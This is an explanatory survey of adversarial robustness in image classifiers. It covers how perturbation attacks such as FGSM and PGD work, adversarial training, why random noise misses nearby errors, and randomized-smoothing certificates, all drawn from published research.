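# Accuracy and adversarial robustness in classifiers: whether they trade off, and whether robustness to weak perturbations implies robustness to the worst case

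## What do accuracy and robustness to perturbations measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep labelling inputs correctly when someone deliberately makes small changes to them. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal numbers, called parameters, until their outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. Such a network can label nearly every ordinary test photograph correctly and still mislabel a slightly altered copy that looks the same to a person.

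Research on this kind of manipulation dates back to 2004, according to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). It reached neural networks in 2013, when *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published that year) showed how to alter handwritten digits and malicious PDF files so that classifiers, including small neural networks, mislabel them. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the weakness in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". Using changes that are hard to see, the researchers changed the label of every image they tried, on every network they studied, and got one batch of unrelated photographs all labelled "ostrich".

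Training a classifier to resist such changes has usually lowered its accuracy on ordinary images, and researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable. They have also called classifiers robust based on tests that turned out to be too mild. Both issues depend on exactly what the reported numbers measure.

### Regions, boundaries and standard accuracy

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel. Each image is therefore 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The other common dataset, ImageNet, is far larger. Its recognition challenge has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs,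 50 for each of 1,000 categories.

Each CIFAR-10 image is therefore a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. The network computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. A decision boundary lies where two labels tie for the highest score, and any step across it, however short, changes the output.

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It depends only on which decision region each input falls in, so a correctly labeled input very close to the boundary counts as much as one far from it.

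### Robust accuracy and the two risks

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, where a perturbation is a change added to the original input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted this definition for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. A single misclassified variant is enough to disqualify an image. Ford and colleagues express the same idea as a distance. They call the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong the "error set", and an image passes if the nearest member of that set is farther away than the largest allowed change.

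Training needs something smoother than a count of right and wrong answers, so researchers work with a loss. The loss $L(x, y; \theta)$ is a number that grows as a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the ordinary goal of training as a low expected loss,

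$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(x, y; \theta)\big],$$

and the robust goal as a low expected adversarial loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels from the source $\mathcal{D}$, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\delta$ is one member of it. The maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst-case perturbation, the one that increases the loss most. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the two risks are error rates, equal to one minus standard accuracy and one minus robust accuracy. $\Delta$ normally includes the zero perturbation, in which case robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy.

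The average is easy to estimate from a test set, but computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. This means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Researchers instead run an attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful perturbation, and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. This share, called measured robust accuracy, can be higher than the true robust accuracy but never lower.

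In a made-up test set of 100 images, a classifier labels 95 correctly, but 35 of those 95 have a harmful perturbation within the allowed set, so robust accuracy is 60%. An attack that finds only 20 of the 35 gives a measured robust accuracy of 75%, and there is no way to tell from that figure that the attack missed 15. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the classifier's answer on a given image. Counting only correctly labeled images with certificates can underestimate robust accuracy, because an image without a proof may still be safe.

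### Norms and budgets

To define the set $\Delta$, researchers need a way to measure the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed under the chosen norm.

On CIFAR-10 the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, so all 3,072 values in an image may change at once, each independently by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

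The $\ell_\infty$ set is a box around the image and the $\ell_2$ set is a ball, and at these budgets neither contains the other. Moving every value by 8/255 stays within the box but takes the image a straight-line distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Moving a single value by 0.5, half its range, stays within the ball but falls outside the box. Although 8/255 is a small change to each value, the box contains a very large number of images. In whole steps of 1/255, each value has 17 possible settings, so the box around a typical image holds roughly $17^{3072}$ variants, or about $10^{3780}$.

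The budget has to be small enough that the true label doesn't change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier's answer should not change when every pixel changes by less than 1/255 of its range, because an ordinary digital image discards detail finer than that. The customary budget of 8/255 is well above this level, and is justified more loosely on the grounds that the picture still plainly shows the same object. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out a hard upper limit: an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

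Researchers generally agree that a small box or ball around an input includes only some of the changes that should not affect its label. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and Tsipras and colleagues describe the choice of the right set of changes as "domain specific". Researchers still use these norms because they are simple and exact, and because hundreds of papers use them, which makes results comparable.

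### Attacks and adversarial training

The simplest widely used attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: 3,072 numbers which give, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply. FGSM throws away the steepness, keeps the direction and moves every value by the full budget:

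$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the worst-case perturbation in the box. In a neural network the loss can curve, so a direction that increases the loss at the original image may no longer increase it at the edge of the box.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the bending by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

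$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y; \theta)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. For the box, this only means moving any value more than 8 from its original back to that limit. (The word "descent" in the attack's name is slightly confusing, since the attack increases the loss.) On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the box and took seven steps of size 2. The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 already followed a gradient step with a projection. The common test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020).

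Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Its goal is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

For each batch of training images, the training loop runs the attack on every image against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack has to be rerun for each batch because every adjustment moves the decision boundary, so a perturbation that was harmful before may no longer be harmful. Seven-step PGD adds seven gradient computations to each parameter update, so training takes several times as much computation.

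Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM-perturbed digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a large perturbation budget of a quarter of the pixel range. The error rate on FGSM-perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, and the error rate was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

Robustness also depends on the quality of the inner search. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD, so they trained on PGD examples. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unmodified test images, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training.

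The formula is attractive because a small inner maximum for an image would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the classifier on it, even one found by a method nobody has invented yet. But training uses the highest loss PGD finds, which may be below the true maximum, so the guarantee is only as reliable as PGD's estimate.

### Four meanings of "weak perturbation"

A perturbation can be weak in four different ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

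A perturbation can be random, produced by a noise generator, a shaky camera or bad weather without regard to the classifier. Tests with random perturbations replace the maximum in the adversarial risk with a second average, taken over those perturbations. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) likewise distinguishes average-case performance on common corruptions from worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. Random perturbations can be large. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, chosen to make the classifier fail, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

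It can come from a poor search. The allowed set is the full one, and someone did look for the worst member, but not very well. Mądry and colleagues tested one trained CIFAR-10 network at one budget, 8/255, with three attacks:

| Attack on the same network | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

All three rows describe the same network, with the same robust accuracy of at most 45.8%, and only the search improved. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is worse than ordinary measurement error. The loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so it may be too high or too low, and more test images bring it closer. Risk measured with a particular attack is biased downwards, which always makes the classifier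 look more robust than it is, and adding test images does not correct this.

A perturbation can be weak because its budget is smaller, such as 4/255 when the question concerns 8/255, even if the norm is the same and the search is excellent. Mądry and colleagues trained networks at a fixed budget and then attacked them at various budgets. The networks were at least as accurate at smaller budgets as at the training budget. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the training budget.

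Finally, the perturbation can be of a different kind from those used in training. A classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes may encounter $\ell_2$ changes, a rotation, a shift in colour, or fog. "Weaker" is imprecise here, since the two sets of perturbations may overlap only partly and neither is necessarily easier. Some benchmarks use perturbations that are both random and of a different kind. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from 15 types of corruption at five severities each, includes snow, motion blur and pixelation. These corruptions aren't chosen to fool the classifier, and they can change pixels by far more than any usual budget. A good score on ImageNet-C is evidence of robustness to random changes of those particular kinds.

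Any classifier that withstands every perturbation in a set $\Delta$ also withstands every subset of $\Delta$, because a maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. So robustness throughout the 8/255 box implies robustness to everything in the 4/255 box, to any random noise that stays inside the larger box, and to anything FGSM or PGD could produce there. It does not guarantee robustness to perturbations outside the box. Ford and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value typically moves a CIFAR-10 image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 5.54, which is eleven times the usual budget. A proof of robustness within that budget would not, by itself, guarantee robustness to such noise.

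The reverse implication fails because a classifier can pass tests on some members of a set and still fail on others. A 20-step attack visits about 20 points in a box that holds some $10^{3780}$ images, so any conclusion about the rest needs a further assumption about how the classifier behaves between the tested points.

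## Why can a classifier survive random noise and fail on chosen perturbations?

For an ordinary image classifier, random and worst-case tests can give almost opposite results. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 without any defence. When they tested it on 100 random perturbations per image, with every pixel value allowed to move by up to 8/255, the network kept 97.64% of its correct answers. Under AutoAttack, a worst-case test, its measured robust accuracy was 0.0%. Adding random noise to the training images raised the random-test score to 99.12%, but the AutoAttack score stayed at 0.0%. A larger network of a different design, a transformer with 307 million parameters, scored 99.3% on the random test and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

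So almost all the variants in the box around a typical image are harmless, yet a good attack finds a harmful one every time. A perfectly flat decision boundary produces this effect if the input has enough dimensions, so the boundary need not be jagged, with thin spikes of error reaching towards the image.

### Why chosen changes add up and random ones cancel

Take a classifier with two labels that computes a linear score,

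$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

and outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose every weight $w_i$ is either +1 or −1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by the sum of the products $w_i\delta_i$.

If a coin flip decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by $\epsilon$, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. Each product has variance $\epsilon^2$, so the sum has variance $d\epsilon^2$ and typically moves the score by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who knows the weights can instead choose the direction of each change so that all the products have the same sign, which moves the score by $\epsilon d$. This is $\sqrt{d}$ times as far, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

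At the usual budget of 8/255, random signs change this score with a standard deviation of about 1.74, while chosen signs can change it by about 96. If an image has a score of 10, random signs would have to push it 5.75 standard deviations in the wrong direction to change the label, which happens about 4 times in a billion. An attacker who chooses the signs only has to change each pixel value by 10/3,072, less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

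Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014, against the then common view that adversarial examples come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They also showed the effect in a linear classifier. A logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the original images, and 99% after FGSM changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range.

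Under an $\ell_\infty$ constraint, the gap between random and chosen perturbations is largest when the classifier weights all pixels equally. If it used only one pixel, random signs would do as well as chosen ones half the time, and the gap would vanish. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the gap doesn't depend on the weights. The worst-case perturbation of a given length points directly towards the boundary, while a random one of the same length typically moves only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as far towards it, because in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the boundary.

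### The half-space model

Ford and colleagues use this geometry to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. With a linear score, the boundary is flat and the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value can change the label only through its component perpendicular to the boundary. That component is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are.

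The formula needs the cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$. $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$. For example, $\Phi(0)$ is 0.5 and $\Phi(-2.33)$ is about 0.01. If the boundary is at distance $D$, a noisy copy crosses it with probability $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$. Solving for the distance gives

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

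In the worked example of Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. Typical noise has length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and so doesn't bring the input any closer to it. If the input had only three numbers, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, but the nearest error would still be 0.23 away. Adding dimensions therefore lengthens the noise without changing the distance to the nearest error.

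The error rate falls extremely fast as the boundary moves away. For $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Distance to nearest error | Share of noisy copies that are errors | Average number of draws per error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16% | 6 |
| 0.23 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.31 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

The last row uses the usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10. An error at that distance appears in about 3 of every 10 million noisy draws, so a million random tests of one image would miss it about three times in four, while PGD would find it in a handful of steps.

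The same arithmetic shows that an image can pass Zhang and colleagues' test and still have an error close by. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.018 per pixel value. For about 90% of the images that their undefended ResNet-18 labelled correctly, it also labelled at least 99% of the noisy copies correctly. If the boundary is flat, an image could just meet the 99% standard with an error only 0.042 away, a twelfth of the usual $\ell_2$ budget.

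Training on noise does not easily lower error rates enough to keep the nearest error far away. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ and tested it on the same noise. About 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1%, which for a flat boundary means there is an error within 0.31 of the image. The requirement is stricter for ImageNet, where they calculate that the error rate in very heavy noise ($\sigma = 0.6$) would have to be below $10^{-15}$ to keep the nearest error more than 5 away. Changes of that size can still be almost imperceptible.

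All of this depends on the shape of the error set. If the errors were instead all the points more than 5.71 from the image, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would still produce an error 1% of the time, but the nearest error would be 5.71 away rather than 0.23. So an error rate in noise doesn't by itself prove that an error lies close to the image.

The error rate in noise does limit how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate in noise is $\mu$ (and below one half), at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. The median distance is largest when the error set is a half-space. In the example with errors beyond 5.71, a typical noisy copy at 5.54 is 0.17 from an error, inside the limit of 0.23. Ford and colleagues tested five trained networks by running PGD from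 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found median distances close to the theoretical maximum. These networks could therefore hardly become more robust around noisy images unless their error rate in noise fell.

### How much larger random noise has to be

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed how far an input must move in a random direction before its label changes. If the boundary is flat, a random step of length $t$ in $d$ dimensions advances about $t/\sqrt{d}$ towards it. The label therefore changes at about $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance to the boundary, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10 and roughly 400 times for ImageNet's larger images. The distance varies a good deal between directions, so their theorem gives a range that holds with high probability.

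The ratio doesn't determine either distance. A classifier whose nearest error was at distance 5 would have the same ratio, and only very large random noise would fool it. High dimension explains why random noise misses a nearby error, but not why training leaves an error so near.

For neural networks, whose boundaries are curved, the theorem holds only if the curvature is small enough, because a random perturbation moves the input a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary. If $r$ is the shortest distance to the boundary, the sideways distance is about $\sqrt{d}\,r$. A surface that bends like a sphere of radius $R$ departs from its tangent plane by about $t^2/2R$ after a sideways distance $t$, which here is $d\,r^2/2R$. The flat approximation holds only if this departure is small compared with $r$, so $R$ must be much larger than $d\,r/2$.

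At each point on the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. $R$ is the smallest radius among these balls. Their proof requires $R$ to be at least $5d$ times the shortest distance from the image to the boundary, and a further constant makes the condition stricter. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, $5d$ is more than 15,000.

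That condition is severe, and they did not verify it directly because $R$ is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary. The boundary looked nearly straight except at junctions where a third class meets the other two, and the theorem does not require those junctions to be smooth.

### Noise that is only slightly chosen

Fawzi and colleagues use the term semi-random noise for a case between pure noise and a full attack. A set of $m$ directions in image space is chosen at random, and the attacker searches for the best combination of only those directions. With $m = 1$ this is random noise, and with $m = d$, the dimension of the image space, it is the ordinary worst case.

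If an attacker can combine only $m$ random directions out of $d$, the shortest harmful change for a flat boundary is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the unrestricted minimum. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, this factor is 10. On CIFAR-10, that means about 31 random directions out of 3,072, where each direction is a pattern over the whole image, not a single pixel. With a single random direction, the factor is about 55. The unrestricted minimum is often far too small to see, so a change 10 times as large may be invisible too.

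The prediction closely matched measurements on trained networks. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks, one trained on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each and a new random set of directions for each image. They divided the measured factor by the predicted $\sqrt{d/m}$, so 1.00 means perfect agreement. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 when the number of directions was between a hundredth and a quarter of the number of dimensions. The ratio varied most between images on MNIST, where its standard deviation was 0.34 with about eight directions, a hundredth of the dimensions. On the two ImageNet networks, the standard deviation was at most 0.08.

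They also tried non-random directions. They built a perturbation entirely from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about one direction for every 228 dimensions. Adding this faint layer of text to a photograph changed the network's classification to "pineapple", though the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

### How closely trained networks follow the half-space prediction

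Ford and colleagues tested their formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Some had ordinary training, some were trained on Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error and compared its distance with the predicted 2.33$\sigma$. They plotted medians over groups of 50 images, and most points lay close to the predicted line. The search stopped at distance 1, so the comparison doesn't cover images whose nearest error is farther away. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper bounds.

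For one CIFAR-10 image, the network mislabelled about 1.7% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.05$. From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.11 from the image, and PGD found one at 0.12. The researchers also averaged many of the errors that random noise had produced. Each was about 2.8 from the image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. Averaging cancelled out the parts of the noise that ran along the boundary and left the shared component that crossed it.

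The formula fits other images less well. For another CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues report a predicted distance of 0.081 and an error found at 0.159. (The 0.21% error rate they give for it would make the prediction 0.115, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and PGD aimed at that label found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error. Counting one kind of error in noise can therefore miss a much closer error of another kind.

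The adversarially trained network departed most from the line. Its nearest known errors were farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. Part of this gap could come from PGD missing closer errors. The rest is a real limit of the model behind the line, since adversarial training moved the boundary away in the worst direction by more than it improved performance in noise. Training on noise had a larger effect on the tolerable noise level than on the distance to the nearest errors.

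MNIST is an exception. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues resists small worst-case changes to digits, but in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. Since the digits are almost purely black and white, the adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round each pixel to one or the other, which removes any small change. Rounding is highly nonlinear, so it's not surprising that the half-space model fails here.

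### What the boundary looks like up close

More recent measurements suggest that a flat boundary works so well as an approximation because the real boundary curves little in most directions, and that the approximation is less accurate in the most harmful ones. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature around 50 CIFAR-10 test images with a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. The boundary was only slightly curved within random sets of directions, but notably more curved within sets built from the most harmful directions. An earlier study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), likewise found that the boundary near natural images is almost flat in the large majority of directions and strongly curved in a few, which different images share.

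This probably explains why the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule holds in practice even though nobody has verified its curvature condition. The condition concerns the boundary's maximum curvature, but a random direction has almost no component along the few strongly curved directions, so their curvature hardly affects it.

But a single flat boundary can't fully explain these failures. Paiton and colleagues took 100 test images and searched for the shortest harmful perturbation of each, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. With one flat boundary, the search would have ended after the first direction, since every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary. Instead, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close in between the directions too. The error set is therefore near the image on many sides, which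 counts against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets.

The half-space prediction changes only moderately when an image has many boundaries nearby instead of one. Suppose that fifty flat boundaries, all at right angles to one another, were equally close to an image, and that noise caused errors 1% of the time in total. Each boundary would then account for 0.02%, which puts it at 3.5$\sigma$ instead of 2.33$\sigma$, a distance only about half larger. This correction is in the same direction as the adversarially trained network's deviation from the prediction, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increases the number of different wrong labels close to an image. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, so extra bending is unlikely to have caused the deviation.

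### What happens with more pixels

If the shortest distance to an error stayed the same as images gained pixels, an attacker could spread the same total change over more pixel values and change each one less. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this happens. The study trained 192 networks on three image collections (vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by generator), each at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For each collection and resolution, it took the most robust of 16 networks and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool that network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

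From the lowest resolution to the highest, the mean squared change needed to cause an error fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated pictures. The number of pixel values rose 39-fold, so the mean squared change would also have fallen 39-fold if the distance to the nearest error had stayed fixed. It would not have fallen at all if the networks had simply averaged neighbouring pixels back down to 64 × 64. The total $\ell_2$ distance in fact grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7, far too little to keep the change per pixel constant. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry combined with the way real images are distributed, or the design of the networks.

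## When does robustness to noise guarantee robustness to the worst case?

Good performance in random noise can guarantee worst-case robustness, but the guarantee applies to a different classifier from the one that performed well. The technique is randomized smoothing. It starts from any existing classifier, known as the base classifier, and runs it on many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. The label that wins the most votes is the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

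$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a 99% share, $R$ is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, slightly more than the usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10.

This is the same formula as in the half-space model, where it gave the distance to the base classifier's nearest error only if the boundary was flat. For the vote, it gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error, whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundary.

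### Why the vote holds

If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the noisy copies centre on the shifted image, and the attack fails as long as the original winning class still gets more than half the votes. The certificate relies only on the fact that the base classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of the original, so it must hold however those errors are arranged.

Errors do the most damage at points that noise around the shifted image hits much more often than noise around the original. The ratio of those two frequencies depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it rises with that distance. The worst arrangement therefore puts every error beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about telling two distributions apart.)

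For a flat boundary the lost votes are easy to count. The winner's share falls from $p$ to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could cut the share from 99% to about 63%, and one of length 0.58 could bring it to 50%. Any other arrangement of the errors costs fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the radius using only the vote shares: for every longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same shares would give a different winner.

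The certificate does not cover the base classifier on its own, which may mislabel an image very close to the original, or even the original itself, because a single point has no effect on the vote over noisy copies. The certificate is therefore consistent with the results for the noise-trained ResNet-18, which did well in random tests and failed completely under AutoAttack. A vote over that network's answers would be a different classifier, but it would not be very robust either. If 99% of the votes go to one class under Gaussian noise as weak as the noise in that test, the certified radius is only about 0.04. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with the same share of votes requires $\sigma$ of about 0.21.

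The same number is an upper bound for the base classifier. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies in the example lie within 0.58 of an error, although a typical copy is 13.9 from the original image. The vote can therefore be robust to perturbations up to 0.58 while the base classifier remains easy to fool on at least half of the noisy images it votes on. Training on noise raises that bound by only a limited amount. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with $\sigma = 0.15$, it labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

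### What the vote costs

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to estimate its share. They replaced the estimate with a lower bound, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, because the true share could be slightly below 100% even if all the copies agree.

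A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure abstained 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit these abstentions by moving an image just inside the certified radius, where two labels nearly tie. The theorem rules out a wrong winner there, but a sampled vote may often return no answer.

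The larger drawback is lower accuracy. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also hides the object. In the 2019 ImageNet results, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ gave 67% standard accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, meaning that 49% of test images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, standard accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

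### Why the guarantee is weak for $\ell_\infty$ budgets

The smoothing certificate covers a ball, while the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is a box, so the ball must reach the box's corners to cover all of it. On CIFAR-10, the corners of the 8/255 box are 1.74 from the image, three times the example's radius of 0.58. A ball of that radius contains only a box of about 2.7/255. An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 has 150,528 values, so the corners of its 4/255 box are 6.1 away, and the same ball covers only a box of about 0.4/255.

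Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms better, and for some norms they were right. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise against perturbations measured by the sum of their absolute changes (the $\ell_1$ norm), and certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 1, up from 40% with the previous best method. For the $\ell_\infty$ box, however, three papers from 2020 proved that no choice of noise removes the dependence on dimension.

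Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ drawn independently for each pixel value. Their argument uses a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Whatever the noise distribution, the noise in the total has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who raises every value by $\epsilon$ moves the total by $\epsilon d$, so a change on the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ per value is enough to overturn the vote. The same arithmetic makes chosen signs much stronger than random ones. Uniform noise is far worse than Gaussian noise, even though its box shape might seem ideal. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it can certify robustness to changes of at most about 0.07/255 per value on CIFAR-10.

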